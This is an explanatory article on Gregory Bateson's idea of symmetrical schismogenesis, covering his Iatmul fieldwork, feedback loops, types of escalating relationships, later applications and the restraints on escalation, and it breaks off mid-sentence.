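# Symmetrical schismogenesis and arms races

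## Bateson, the Iatmul and the idea of feedback

Symmetrical schismogenesis is a process in which two parties answer each other with more and more of the same behaviour, each reaction pushing the other further. Boasting that draws out louder boasting is the usual example. The English anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) introduced the term in the 1930s after fieldwork in villages on the Sepik River in New Guinea. In 1946 he published a two-part article on armaments races in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the atomic bomb project had started the year before. Bateson's term describes only the form of an exchange, so it fits two governments that each build warheads because the other does as well as it fits two clans that trade insults. But governments have budgets, laboratories and general staffs, which the Sepik clans did not, so the likeness suggests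 where to look for an explanation without supplying one.

### From zoology to the Sepik

Bateson came to anthropology from biology. His father, William Bateson, was one of the founders of modern genetics and coined the word "genetics". Servais recounts in *Gregory Bateson* that William named his son after Gregor Mendel. Gregory took a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge in 1925. He changed fields after the anthropologist A. C. Haddon told him, on a train out of Cambridge, that he would teach him and send him to New Guinea.

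Bateson considered his first fieldwork, among the Baining of New Britain, a failure. His work with the Iatmul, a people of the middle Sepik, began in 1929 and continued into the 1930s, according to his obituary in *American Anthropologist*, *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* (1982). On the Sepik he met the American anthropologist Margaret Mead, whom he later married and with whom he worked in Bali. During the Second World War he served in Asia with the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency. Afterwards he worked mostly in medical institutions and animal laboratories, where he studied schizophrenia and dolphin behaviour. He never held a regular post in an anthropology department.

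Bateson kept the biologist's habit of comparing forms. In a 1940 talk, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), he explained that he had come to understand Iatmul society by thinking about animals. An earthworm or a lobster is a row of segments, and each segment restrains the one behind it. A jellyfish has similar parts around a centre, and no part comes first. Iatmul society reminded him of the jellyfish because it had no chiefs, whereas European societies, with their ranks, reminded him of the lobster.

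Bateson illustrated the comparison with a case in which somebody had defiled a ceremonial house belonging to a single junior age grade, a set of men of similar standing in the initiation system. The other members were very angry, but when Bateson asked whether they would kill one of the culprit's pigs, they said of course not, because he was a member of their own grade. If he had done the same in the big senior house, which several grades shared, his own grade would have defended him and the other grades would have started a brawl. Punishment came only from rival groups of equal standing. Sovereign states are in a roughly similar position, since they are formal equals and no authority above them can simply end a quarrel.

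### Proud men and rival initiators

In *Naven* (1936), the book that came out of this fieldwork, Bateson described the Iatmul as a proud, head-hunting people who lived in villages of two hundred to a thousand. The men's life centred on the ceremonial house, a building up to 120 feet long used for ritual, gossip and debate. A man who entered it knew that the others were watching and usually responded by performing, either swaggering or clowning. There was no inherited rank, and men won standing through war, sorcery, secret knowledge, wealth and playing to the audience.

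The debates show how this worked. A speaker stood at a carved stool and beat it with bunches of leaves as he talked. The speakers often argued over who owned ancestral names, since clans tried to steal one another's ancestors by stealing their names. The most learned men had memorized between ten and twenty thousand of these names. As both sides grew excited, men would leap up and dance with their spears, threatening violence, and then subside. This could happen three or four times in one debate without a fight. But sometimes an exasperated speaker would blurt out a secret about the other side's ancestors and mime one of their myths in a mocking dance. A brawl would start before he had finished, and it could lead to a long feud of killings by sorcery.

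The women tended fish traps alone in small canoes and bartered the catch for sago (a starch from palm trees) at markets, where there was a lot of talk and little haggling. Bateson found them jolly and ready to cooperate, while the men were so preoccupied with points of pride that they found cooperation hard. He did not think the women meek, since they could take the first step in courtship and people admired a woman of courage.

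Bateson's word for this kind of difference was *ethos*, the emotional style that a culture makes standard for a group of its members. He defined it formally as the expression of "a culturally standardised system" that organises people's instincts and feelings. One of his examples was a group of young English intellectuals. When they are being witty and a little cynical, a sincere remark meets a moment's silence, and the speaker feels that he has made a blunder. On another evening, the same people may talk earnestly, and a joke falls flat. The tone of a casual group can change from one night to the next, but in a settled group, such as the fellows who dine together at a Cambridge college, customs grow up around the tone and maintain it.

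Ethos affects escalation by determining which replies feel natural. Among men whose ethos rewards display, the natural reply to a boast is a better boast, and a man who lets one pass loses face. Bateson saw this most dramatically in the initiation of boys. The initiators, who belonged to rival halves of the community (moieties), scarred the boys' backs and then bullied them with harsh tricks for about a week. At one point, one half decided that the boys had suffered as much as they could stand and proposed leaving out an episode. The other half began to brag that the lenient men were afraid of how splendidly their rivals would carry out the bullying. The lenient half then performed the episode with some extra savagery.

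This small incident has a feature that recurs in arguments about arms races. One side wanted less cruelty but added to it, because the other side had made restraint look like fear.

The book takes its title from the naven, a ceremony that honours a person's achievements, above all a boy's first killing of an enemy. The mother's brother may dress as a ragged woman and play the fool, while some of the female relatives strut about in men's finery.

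Bateson himself called his New Guinea facts "very meagre", and he wrote at the end of the book that he could not claim to have demonstrated any theory with them. He also saw that schismogenesis is a change over time, whereas he had set out to describe the culture as it stood, without its history. He observed rivalry, and in the initiation he observed one round of it getting worse, but he inferred that it would grow without limit if nothing held it back. Iatmul society had plainly not broken up, so either the tendency was weaker than he supposed or something was restraining it.

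### The thermostat and the steam engine

In 1936 Bateson could state this puzzle but had no good answer to it, although he had half of the idea he needed. *Naven* contains a passage on circular causes that uses a car engine as its example. The magneto makes electricity because the engine is running, and the engine runs because the magneto supplies the sparks. He thought such circles were a universal property of working systems, including societies. He later said that he had lacked the concept of negative feedback.

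Bateson heard about feedback in 1942, at a Macy Foundation conference in the United States, where Warren McCulloch and Julian Bigelow were talking excitedly about it. When he came back from the war, he asked the foundation to hold a meeting on the subject and learned that it had just arranged one, with McCulloch in the chair. He joined the series that followed, the Macy conferences on cybernetics, alongside the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann. Cybernetics is the study of how machines, organisms and groups regulate themselves. Its central idea is the causal loop, in which A affects B, B affects C, and C affects A again. A change anywhere in the loop eventually comes back to where it started.

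The loop can return the change in two ways. In *negative feedback* an increase triggers something that reduces it. A house with a thermostat is the familiar case. When the temperature rises above a certain point, the thermometer switches the furnace off and the house cools. When it falls below another point, the furnace comes on again. The temperature wobbles around the setting and never gets far from it. In *positive feedback* an increase comes back as a further increase. (The words carry no praise or blame, and much positive feedback is disastrous.)

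Bateson's own example, in the epilogue he added to *Naven* in 1958, was a steam engine with a governor, a device with weighted arms that the engine spins. The faster the piston moves, the faster the governor turns and the wider its arms swing out. In an ordinary engine, the wider the arms swing, the less steam reaches the cylinder, so the piston slows down. If the engine slows too much, the arms drop and more steam comes in.

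Now suppose someone builds the governor the other way round, so that wider arms let in more steam. The loop still closes, but a slightly faster piston now brings in more steam, which drives the piston faster still. Engineers call this *runaway*, meaning growth that positive feedback drives until resources run out, an outside restraint stops it or something breaks. The engine speeds up until it is using all the available steam or until the flywheel or another part breaks.

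A self-correcting loop can differ from a runaway one by a single link. Bateson's rule was that a self-correcting loop needs at least one link of the type "more of this, less of that". Strictly, it needs an odd number of them, since two cancel each other out. Someone studying a rivalry can therefore go round the loop link by link, looking for a place where more of one thing leads to less of another. If there is none, nothing inside the rivalry will stop it.

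Positive feedback does not always end in runaway, however. If each boast is a fifth stronger than the one it answers, the boasting is about six times as strong after ten replies (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If each is a fifth weaker, it falls to about a tenth of its original strength. People answer boasts with boasts in both cases, but the boasting escalates only when each reply is stronger than the last.

Bateson noted that a correction can go wrong by being too large, too small or too late. One that is too large or too late can throw a system from one extreme to the other. He had already remarked in 1949 that the same physical circuit may either correct changes or amplify them, depending on its load and on how quickly impulses travel round it.

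An engine is a poor model for a quarrel in one respect, because its parts push on each other, whereas people respond to what they think the other's act means. *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* records that Bateson liked to illustrate this with a stone and a dog. A kicked stone moves with the energy of the kick, but a kicked dog moves with the energy of its own metabolism, because it has understood something. In a 1978 passage that Servais quotes, he said much the same of billiard balls, which "do not respond to each other's responses", and he named armaments races among the processes that depend on such responses. An insult or a new weapon therefore works as a signal. The party that receives it draws on its own resources to reply, and the reply depends on how that party interprets the signal, which it may do wrongly.

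In 1936 Bateson had suggested that two opposing kinds of schismogenesis might happen to balance among the Iatmul. By 1958 he thought this unsatisfactory because it relied on coincidence. Using the idea of feedback, he now asked whether a rise in rivalry itself set off something that reduced rivalry, as a rise in temperature shuts off a furnace. He suggested that the naven might have this effect.

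### The texts in order

Bateson worked on schismogenesis for more than thirty years, and his vocabulary changed on the way. What he called a "vicious circle" is also a "regenerative" circle in 1949, a term he borrowed from communications engineering, and in 1958 it is positive feedback. The main texts are these:

- 1935: "Culture Contact and Schismogenesis", a short article that sets out the idea and applies it in passing to the nations of Europe.
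- 1936: *Naven*, with the Iatmul evidence. By Bateson's account it "had fallen flat on its face" when it first came out.
- 1946: "The Pattern of an Armaments Race", the two-part article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.
- 1949: "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State", an essay on a society in which he found no schismogenic sequences. It also takes up the equations for arms races that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, had published in 1939.
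- 1958: the second edition of *Naven*, with the original text unchanged and a new epilogue on feedback.
- 1972: *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the collected essays. The pieces of 1935 and 1949 are in it, and the armaments article is not.

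## Symmetrical, complementary and reciprocal relationships

In *Naven*, Bateson defined schismogenesis, from the Greek for "cleft" and "origin", as "differentiation in the norms of individual behaviour resulting from cumulative interaction between individuals". The interaction must be cumulative, with each exchange starting where the last one left off, and it must change a norm, which is behaviour that people on each side have come to treat as ordinary. Two neighbours fit the definition if they shout at each other a little louder every week until shouting is simply how they talk, but not if they shout once and then go back to greeting each other as before.

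Bateson chose the word "individuals" deliberately. He found phrases such as "Group Mind" almost meaningless, and proposed to define social psychology as the study of how individuals react to the reactions of other individuals. Such a study would follow A's act, B's reply, and the effect of that reply on A. Even so, he applied the term "schismogenesis" freely to clans, classes and nations. A claim that two nations are in schismogenesis is therefore shorthand for what particular ministers, officers and voters are doing, and those details need to be supplied.

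Bateson's 1935 article responded to a memorandum in which three American anthropologists set out how to study contact between peoples with different cultures. He widened "contact" to include groups that already live side by side, such as clans, the two sexes, or the old and the young. He expected to learn more from these quiet cases than from violent ones, just as a physicist would not choose to study gravity in an earthquake.

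### Three ways of answering

Bateson sorted relationships by comparing how the members of a group treat one another with how they treat the other group.

In a *symmetrical* relationship, each group has one set of manners for its own members and another for outsiders, and both sets are the same in the two groups. Both groups may be relaxed at home and boastful abroad, so that boasting becomes the standard reply to boasting. Bateson's examples were clans, villages and the nations of Europe. The men of one Iatmul village might say, for instance, that their initiation is the fiercest on the river. The men of the next village hear this as a claim to be the better men, and answer that theirs is fiercer. Repeating the original boast would only match this reply, so the first village has to claim more, or make its initiation harsher so that the claim is true. Bateson himself heard an opening boast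 of this kind from men of the village of Komindimbit, who told him that their initiatory "crocodile" had more fierceness than any other on the river. He thought that it was indeed more savage than those of two other villages.

In a *complementary* relationship, the two groups do different things that fit together, such as asserting and submitting. For example, a master might give an order a little more sharply than usual, and the servant, who is expected to submit, gives way. The master learns that sharpness works and gives a sharper order next time, so the servant has to submit further. Each makes the other more extreme, though neither wants to do what the other does. Bateson also listed showing off paired with admiring, and fostering paired with feebleness, where one person's care makes the other more helpless and so in need of more care. He thought that Iatmul men showed off more because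 the women admired them, and that the show in turn brought the women together as an audience.

The third kind of relationship is *reciprocal*. Suppose that group A sometimes sells sago to group B, and B sometimes sells sago to A. In each sale one group sells and the other buys, but over time each does both. Bateson held that this pattern balances itself and does not tend towards schismogenesis. If A always sells sago and B always sells fish, he classed the relationship as complementary. An observer would have to watch many sales to tell the two kinds apart.

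Bateson presented the scheme as a first attempt. He could point to only two symmetrical patterns, boasting and commercial rivalry, and asked for a proper survey of others. He also assumed, as a general law, that groups with complementary roles must differ in how their own members treat one another, but he listed this among the points that still needed checking.

### Becoming alike while splitting apart

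Bateson called the symmetrical process differentiation, even though the rivals behave alike, because they direct the same aspirations and behaviour at different groups. The people of village A are friendly to A and boastful to B, and the people of village B do the reverse. As the boasting grows, each village treats outsiders less and less like its own people. In a footnote, Bateson compared the two forms of schismogenesis to two ways a religious sect can break up. In a schism, both halves keep the same doctrine and compete, as symmetrical rivals do, whereas in a heresy the new group adopts an opposed doctrine, which is closer to the complementary case.

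Rivals can grow more alike while both grow more extreme. Suppose one side begins with 10 units of boasting and the other with 6, and in every round each side adds a fifth of the other's current level. After one round they stand at 11.2 and 8, and after ten rounds at about 49.8 and 49.3. The total has grown about sixfold, while the gap has shrunk from 4 units to less than half a unit.

In *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes*, the anthropologist Bjørn Thomassen (2010) argues that schismogenesis is just as much a process of *un-differentiation*, in which rivals grow alike by copying each other and lose the ability to tell important differences from trivial ones. In ethnic conflicts, two sides can magnify small differences while each imitates the worst in the other. He also cites a dispute between farmers and nature protectionists in which the opponents mimicked each other until they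 had nearly forgotten what they disagreed about. He thinks Bateson failed to separate schism from "differentiation", a word social theorists often use for a healthy development.

Thomassen has a good point about the symmetrical form, and the arithmetic above supports it. The point applies less well to the complementary form, since a master and a servant who drive each other to extremes become less and less alike. He also doubts that cybernetics can describe schismogenesis at all, because he sees the process as a corruption of human knowledge that people who thrive on confusion carry forward. He only sketches this argument, relying on an earlier article he wrote with Agnes Horvath, and does not work through a case step by step.

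He also calls schismogenesis a kind of negative reciprocity, meaning an exchange of harms, as in theft or war. Bateson uses the word differently, calling a relationship reciprocal when it stays in balance.

### What turns an exchange into a contest

Bateson held that schismogenesis is impossible unless something keeps the parties together, such as a common interest, mutual dependence or their social status. Without such a bond, people usually walk away from a boaster. A husband and wife share a household, and the Iatmul clans shared a village and its ceremonial house. Bateson wrote that "we know nothing" about what these bonds are and how they affect the process.

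The parties must also feel the act in a certain way. Bateson illustrated this with a gift, in which A gives B an object and B accepts it.

- People may see the gift as a triumph for A, the giver. If B then tries to give more, the two are in a symmetrical contest like the potlatch, the feast at which hosts on the Pacific coast of North America won standing by giving wealth away. If A goes on giving and B goes on receiving, a complementary relationship grows up between them, with A as something like a patron.
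- People may see it as a triumph for B, who has got something out of A. Bateson thought that this attitude could lead to a rivalry like that between traders, each trying to come off best.
- People may see it as a triumph for nobody. Giving and receiving are then signs of friendship, and more of them may bring A and B closer together.

The same act can begin a rivalry, a hierarchy or a friendship, and an observer who only counted gifts would miss the difference. For Bateson, the emotional emphasis a culture puts on an act mattered more than its content, so he needed the idea of ethos before he could explain escalation.

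If the only evidence that a gift counted as a triumph is that a rivalry followed, then calling it a triumph does not explain the rivalry. An investigator would need independent evidence, such as how local people talk about generous men or whether the recipient looks pleased or ashamed. Bateson had plenty of such evidence about Iatmul pride, but his gift example is a thought experiment.

### Learning to expect a rival

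*Naven* did not explain why answering a boast with a slightly bigger one today should make the two parties readier to boast tomorrow, and Bateson later thought its theory depended on the answer. In the 1958 epilogue he answered that, besides the particular response, they learn what kind of situation to expect. He called this *deutero-learning*, or learning to learn.

His first illustration comes from the psychology laboratory. In Ivan Pavlov's type of experiment, a signal such as a bell comes before food, and the animal can't affect whether the food arrives. In another type, the animal gets food by doing something, such as pressing a lever. Bateson supposed that each animal learns more than its particular task. The first comes to live as if events could be foreseen but never influenced, a sort of fatalism, and the second as if its own actions brought rewards. He thought people do something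 similar. A psychiatrist may have little interest in the fact that a patient learned to type as a child, but becomes interested when she describes how her aunt rewarded or punished her during the lessons, because that may have shaped how she now deals with people in general.

Applied to rivalry, the argument runs in a circle:

1. A person who keeps meeting boasts with boasts forms a habit of expecting a contest with that rival, and perhaps with other people too.
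2. Because he expects a contest, he behaves in a way that puts others into one.
3. They in turn learn to expect contests, and treat him accordingly.
4. Their behaviour confirms what he expected and strengthens the habit.

Bateson used this loop to explain why schismogenesis has a direction. He noted that predators and prey also drive each other's development, and he compared their evolving means of attack and defence to arms races between nations. Natural selection can cause this development without any animal learning, but he assumed that learning was an additional cause in schismogenesis and arms races.

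If Bateson was right, a rivalry could outlast the quarrel that began it, and a party trained by one rival might start treating a newcomer as a rival too. He proposed the mechanism without testing it. He did not report following any Iatmul man's expectations over the years, and in *Naven* he admitted that he had not studied the children.

### From a workable answer to mutual hostility

Bateson had no carefully collected record of any schismogenesis from beginning to end, and he presented his account of the stages as opinion.

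Bateson thought that such a relationship begins well because its pattern solves a problem for both sides. In colonial New Guinea, for example, several hundred peoples with very different cultures had come into contact with Europeans, and most had adopted much the same manner for dealing with them. The manner went with pidgin English and its gestures, and Bateson thought it suited the need to humour Europeans, who were sometimes domineering and always hard to predict. It was foreign to the peoples' own cultures. He was constantly shocked by the behaviour of Iatmul men who had come home from the plantations, and supposed that those who had never left felt the same. He also gave the example of a husband who carries over from childhood a pattern in which he is feeble and a woman looks after him, which may at first suit both partners.

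As the pattern grows, each party specialises in its role, and Bateson thought this distorted their personalities because other sides of them went unused. The relationship becomes uncomfortable. He suggested, while noting that the idea needed checking, that people may then try to recover the old satisfaction by doing even more of what once worked, which makes matters worse. For example, the wife fusses more and the husband becomes more helpless.

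Each side then becomes hostile because it blames the other for what it has become. The two sides also find it harder to understand each other's feelings, at least in the complementary form, and they grow envious. Serfs envy aristocrats, while aristocrats tire of their own style and crave the simple life. Envy is harder to explain between symmetrical rivals, such as two boastful clans, because they have neglected the same things and neither has developed what the other lacks.

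In the last stage, the parties stop trying to fit in with each other. Each now reacts against the kind of person or group the other has become, and the relationship grows steadily less stable. Bateson thought this could explain why a marriage both partners had once enjoyed could later seem to them to have been bound to fail.

He also guessed at the shape of the curve. If each party reacts to the other's reactions, he wrote, the change should follow some simple mathematical law, perhaps even an exponential curve, which grows by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. In the calculation above, the total grows by exactly a fifth in every round, so it does follow such a curve. But that is because each side's increase is a fixed fraction of the other's level. If each new boast merely beat the last by the same small margin, the curve would be a straight line. The exponential therefore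 depends on how strongly people reply, which Bateson had not measured. He doubted that anyone could measure it in most cases, and hoped for some isolated one in which a single detail of behaviour would serve as an index. (Richardson had a more convenient index in spending on arms.)

Schismogenesis might speed up when a rivalry pushes someone past what their culture allows, because the act may shock the other side into an extreme reply, although the same taboos may also hold people back. A belief that the story must end in tragedy might also speed it up. Bateson thought that psychiatric patients, who were often preoccupied with destiny, might decline faster because of that preoccupation. He did not spell out how, but one plausible way is that someone who is sure of a breakdown sees no point in holding back, and so helps to bring it about. By the same reasoning, he thought that a husband and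 wife might benefit simply from understanding the pattern they were caught in.

### Where the definition stops

Thomassen finds schismogenesis between rival schools of philosophy, between Left and Right in party politics, between feuding families, and between people who eat everything and people who eat almost nothing. An idea this easy to apply needs to be tested on some hard cases to show what it excludes.

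Bateson counted commercial rivalry as symmetrical, and price competition is an example. Two petrol stations on the same road cut their prices in turn, and neither can ignore the other because they want the same drivers. But if each owner charges the most profitable price given what the other charges, the cuts will stop somewhere near cost, and neither owner need feel or behave any differently towards the other. They have exchanged like for like with hardly any change in norms. If the owners begin to sell at a loss, take each cut as an insult and want above all to see the other close, the case fits Bateson's account of schismogenesis much better.

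Sport is similarly ambiguous. A football match is clearly a symmetrical relationship, because both teams try to do the same thing under the same rules. However, each match starts at nil–nil, so goals do not accumulate from one meeting to the next. Schismogenesis would need something that carries over, such as fouls that get rougher each season because the players remember the last game. Clubs that spend more on players every year because their rivals did might also qualify.

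The hardest case is one in which the two sides are not responding to each other. Two villages that both suffer raids from a third might strengthen their fences every year, and a chart of the fences would look just like a rivalry. To tell the difference, an observer would have to ask what the first village would do if the second stopped building. If it would carry on exactly as before, the raids are the cause. Bateson suggested a similar question about politicians, namely how far they were reacting to their opponents' reactions and how far they were attending to the conditions they were supposed to be dealing with. In practice a village may be responding to both the raiders and its neighbour, and a rivalry can begin when one village starts to worry about how well armed the other has become.

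Graeber and Wengrow (2018), in *Many Seasons Ago*, extend the term, which they spell "schizmogenesis", to neighbouring societies that define themselves by contrast. They compare foraging peoples in two regions of North America's Pacific coast. On the Northwest Coast, nobles held hereditary ranks, gave competitive banquets and kept slaves captured in war. In northern California, slavery was rare, and people expected their leaders to work hard, look inward for spiritual purpose, and pursue wealth in money without living lavishly. Graeber and Wengrow argue that differences in food supply cannot fully explain this contrast, and that people knew what their neighbours were like and deliberately built institutions that inverted their values.

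This process differs from the boasting match, in which each side answers with more of what the other does. A society that rejects slavery because its neighbours keep slaves is refusing to imitate them. The process does not quite fit Bateson's complementary form either, because one society's frugality does not give the other a role to play, as submission does for a master. The closest match in *Naven* is the last stage, when people behave as they do chiefly in reaction against the other party. To count as schismogenesis in the 1936 sense, the contrast would also have to build up through repeated exchanges, with Californian thrift making the northern nobles more extravagant and their extravagance making the Californians thriftier. Such exchanges could have produced two sharply different cultures on one coast, but so could a history in which the Californians recoiled from slave-raiding and the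 northerners took no notice.

### Rival initiators and rival fishers

Most of Bateson's evidence for the symmetrical form came from the initiation of boys, above all from the episode in which taunts drove the lenient moiety to extra savagery. Some details in *Naven* affect how much that episode can prove. Two groups of initiators worked at the same time on opposite sides of the ceremonial house, each with its own novices, and bickered constantly over how well they did the work. The disputed episode, a severe slapping called *tshimangka*, "the fish", had already been put off from day to day because the boys had suffered so much. Afterwards, while the boys were still spitting blood, the spokesman who had wanted to omit the slapping assured Bateson that his side had hit harder because of the taunts.

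This is good evidence for a single link in the loop, because a participant gave the rival's taunt as his reason, but it is poor evidence for accumulation. Bateson did not report that initiations were harsher than they had been ten years earlier, and he judged the rivalry between the moieties to be stable. During one ceremony the men were supposed to beat secret gongs day and night for months, but the rhythm rarely lasted more than two or three days before the moieties quarrelled. They resumed it as soon as each quarrel was over. As far as anyone recorded, the rivalry did not get worse over these repeated quarrels.

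*Naven* also describes the collapse of a ritual system in the village of Mindimbit, where labour migration was more to blame than rivalry. Boys were leaving to work on plantations and coming back scornful of the initiation, which weakened it. Then a woman noticed a bamboo flute, which women were not supposed to see, in her husband's basket. An old man and the members of the opposite moiety smashed her pots. Still not satisfied, they showed all the sacred objects to every small boy in the village that night, including toddlers. The men's wounded pride may have decided how the system ended, and the village's initiation never recovered its standing.

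The evidence for the complementary form is incomplete too. Iatmul men reacted to a widow's mourning songs with cruel caricature, and Bateson saw in this a possible schismogenesis between the sexes. He did not know how the widow reacted to the caricature, so he had evidence of influence in only one direction.

Later fieldwork has applied the idea to people who can speak in public meetings. In 2014 Hannah Harrison and Philip Loring described a long quarrel over salmon in Upper Cook Inlet, Alaska, as schismogenesis. They compared it with the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. They argued that both kinds of escalation happen when institutions fail to treat people fairly.

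Loring (2016), in *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems*, gives the background. Commercial crews catch most of the fish with nets, while anglers and tourist guides fish the rivers upstream. For decades they have argued over king salmon, the prize catch, without violence. The anglers' side says that each fish brings in more money if a tourist catches it, and the commercial side says that its right to fish does not depend on that. Then the king salmon runs declined, and in 2012 the state closed fisheries on both sides. The set-netters, a commercial group that fishes from fixed places on the east side of the inlet, fished for only one day before the closure and ended the year with a catch 82 per cent below average, while the anglers had an above-average year. Afterwards the quarrel grew much nastier. People dehumanised each other, there were allegations of illegal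 spying, and advocates for sport fishing tried to have set-netting abolished by law.

Some of this looks a lot like what Bateson described. Each side was sure the other had more political influence and was threatening its right to fish, so each had a reason to press harder. The hostility was also out of proportion to the disagreement. In research that Loring cites, local people from all the fisheries shared a core set of priorities, including sustainable fishing and the survival of local traditions. In a survey of Alaskans who fish the Kenai River with hand-held nets, most thought there were enough fish to go round and that every group had a right to them.

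The decline in king salmon complicates the diagnosis because it set both sides on edge at once from outside the relationship. In all but three years since 1996, the river anglers had caught more king salmon than the set-netters, yet the set-netters bore the blame in the local press. Loring argues that people escalate in this way only when they believe that the system is unfair or that their basic rights are unprotected. If he is right, showing the fishers the pattern they are caught in, as Bateson hoped to do with unhappy couples, would not resolve the set-netters' main grievance.

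## What keeps escalation in check

The Iatmul villages had not torn themselves apart by the time Bateson arrived, although they should have done so long before if every boast drew a bigger one. In 1936 he recognized that the problem extended beyond the Iatmul. His account of how marriages break down made it hard to understand how any marriage could succeed, yet many did, and some recovered after a bad patch. He concluded that something must be holding schismogenesis back or continually undoing it.

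Bateson borrowed the term *dynamic equilibrium* from chemistry, where it describes two opposite reactions running at the same speed, so that nothing seems to change although neither has stopped. A rivalry in this state would look steady to a visitor, while the people in it went on provoking and placating each other. The steady level of hostility may be high. The stable rivalry between the initiatory moieties, as Bateson described it, normally included ritual combat and continual brawls. A restraint can therefore stop a rivalry from getting worse and still leave it dangerous, a possibility that also matters for the Cold War build-up.

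In 1935 and 1936 Bateson listed possible restraints. He had no carefully collected evidence for any of them and offered them as suggestions based on general knowledge of how people behave.

### Knowing how far is too far

The simplest restraint is that people learn where to stop. An Iatmul boy learned to admire harshness, but he also learned that others would take revenge if he carried it too far. If a man became too violent, his wives ran away, his brothers-in-law turned against him, and he lived in fear of sorcery or murder. Even success in head-hunting could cause resentment. People in the village of Palimbai still held a grudge against Malenembuk, a warrior who had died about four generations earlier, because whenever he stood in the bow of the war canoe he did all the killing and left nobody for the others.

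These limits work on a single man because the rest of the village can punish him. They are weaker against a whole clan, since the only people likely to punish it are its rivals, whose revenge continues the quarrel.

The Iatmul had ways of ending a quarrel between groups, although Bateson left them off his list. While he was watching an initiation in Komindimbit, a woman from another village climbed a tree to spy on the secret flutes. The men who had just paid to see the flutes took offence, and some of them ran off with sticks to look for her. They came back without beating her, probably because they could not find her. Members of the other moiety then calmed them down and persuaded them to accept compensation of two mother-of-pearl crescents and two large shells.

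The Iatmul also had a rule for men with relatives on both sides of a quarrel. If a man's mother's clan quarrelled with his wife's clan, he had a duty to stand between them and stop the fight, or else keep out of it. Bateson several times saw men step in to stop brawls, but he never found out how they were related to the fighters. He assumed that they were afraid of the colonial government, and it did not occur to him that such "kill-joy conduct" might be normal among the Iatmul. If the peacemakers did have relatives on both sides, he had seen this restraint at work without recording it.

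### Cricket, clowning and common enemies

Bateson also suggested processes that counteract schismogenesis. He thought that no healthy relationship was purely symmetrical or purely complementary, and that a little of one type might do a lot to stabilize the other. His example was an English squire, whose relationship with the villagers is unequal and not always comfortable. If the squire plays in the village cricket match even once a year, they compete as equals, and this may ease the strain far more than one afternoon would suggest. A little inequality might help two equal rivals in the same way, for instance if one fell ill and the other looked after him.

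A sudden change in how rivals treat each other may also ease the tension. Iatmul men often shifted from harshness to clowning, and Bateson suggested that a man might do this when he felt the strain, which would slow the escalation. In debates, a speaker might threaten to rape his opponents and act this out in an obscene dance, while they smiled or shouted ironic encouragement. But clowning could also start fights, as mocking pantomime dances sometimes set off brawls.

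Mutual dependence is a more obvious restraint. If one group always sells sago and the other always sells fish, each has a reason to stay on good terms with the other. Bateson added that in a complementary relationship the two sides may come to need each other more as they grow further apart, until the need balances the hostility. Symmetrical rivals have less to offer each other that the other side cannot do for itself. Bateson did not expect much from reciprocal trade between rivals. He observed in 1935 that the nations of Europe were deliberately cutting such trade as their rivalry grew, which weakened the restraint just when they needed it.

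Two groups may also draw together because of something outside them, such as a royal jubilee, a foreign enemy or bad weather. Bateson thought that head-hunting raids on other communities had probably helped to control the rivalry between the moieties. Uniting against an enemy can be dangerous, because the relationship with the enemy is itself liable to schismogenesis and may be harder to control than the original rivalry. The effect may also depend on whether the new conflict divides people along the same lines as the old one. Bateson supposed that a war between two capitalist states might calm the conflict between fascists and communists inside each of them, whereas a war against Russia, presented as a war on communism, might have a very different effect.

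Affection can build up as hostility does, with each kindness prompting another. In 1936 Bateson supposed that love would grow exponentially if nothing got in its way. By 1949 he doubted that love or rivalry followed such a curve, and expected the intensity of both to rise to a climax and then drop, as it does in sex and many simple contests. If so, a rivalry may end because the rivals have had their fight. He also suspected that the hope of this release leads people into contests they would otherwise think unwise, in which case that hope contributes to escalation.

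### Why a balance needs a link

Bateson gave up the idea that the two kinds of schismogenesis balanced by coincidence because he saw nothing that would make them equally strong. In a chemical equilibrium, by contrast, the products of one reaction are the raw material of the reverse reaction, so the reverse reaction speeds up as they accumulate, until the two rates are equal.

A fixed amount of restraint can hold steady a rivalry that grows in proportion to its size only if nothing disturbs the balance. Suppose a rivalry stands at 10 units and grows by a fifth each round, while restraint removes 2 units a round, so that growth and restraint cancel exactly. If a quarrel pushes the rivalry up to 11, it gains 2.2 units in the next round and loses only 2, and after ten rounds it stands at about 16. If a quiet spell brings it down to 9, it falls to about 4 in the same time.

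If restraint grows faster than the rivalry, it can return the rivalry to a steady level. For example, a rivalry at 11 units might gain 2.2 and lose 2.4 to restraint, while at 9 units it would gain 1.8 and lose 1.6. It would then move back towards 10 from either side.

The restraints Bateson listed can be sorted by whether they strengthen as rivalry grows. The village plays cricket once a year however badly the squire and the villagers are getting on, so cricket is a fixed restraint unless somebody arranges extra matches when tempers rise. Revenge against a violent man does increase with his violence. Bateson's 1949 essay on Bali gave two more examples of restraints that respond to the level of rivalry. A government may step in when economic competition becomes too intense, and physical limits such as friction and fatigue hardly matter at low intensity but matter a great deal at high intensity.

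By 1958 Bateson thought that he had already described a restraint of this responsive kind, in the opening chapters of *Naven*.

### The boastful nephew

The mother's brother of the person being honoured plays the leading part in a naven. The Iatmul also used this term for many more distant relatives, and in some villages one of them usually performed. Bateson watched a naven in Palimbai for a young man who had made his first large canoe. Two of his uncles dressed as widows, in filthy old skirts and ashes, with string around their bellies as if they were pregnant and lumps of stale sago pancake hanging from their noses. They hobbled about the village asking in cracked voices where their "child" was, because they had a fowl to give him. The children shrieked with laughter whenever they fell over. The young man had gone away or hidden to avoid seeing it.

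If the uncles had found the young man, one of them could have shamed himself further by rubbing his buttocks down the young man's shin. A nephew who received this salute was supposed to hurry to fetch shell valuables for his uncle, nominally one for each rub. In this case the young man received the fowl and owed his uncles shells at a later date.

Uncles also used the gesture to check boasting. A nephew could properly boast in front of his mother's brother, but if he overdid it, the uncle would make as if to present his buttocks. This usually silenced him. On a later visit, Bateson learned that an uncle would even threaten naven when a baby nephew urinated in his lap.

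In 1958 Bateson argued that boasting was the key to the naven ceremony. By boasting, the nephew sets himself up as his uncle's rival. The uncle responds with exaggerated, comic submission instead of boasting back or putting him in his place. This makes it hard for the nephew to keep competing and leaves him embarrassed and in debt. On this view, spearing a fish or killing an enemy calls for a naven because it too raises the nephew towards his uncle's level.

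The argument about society as a whole has several steps:

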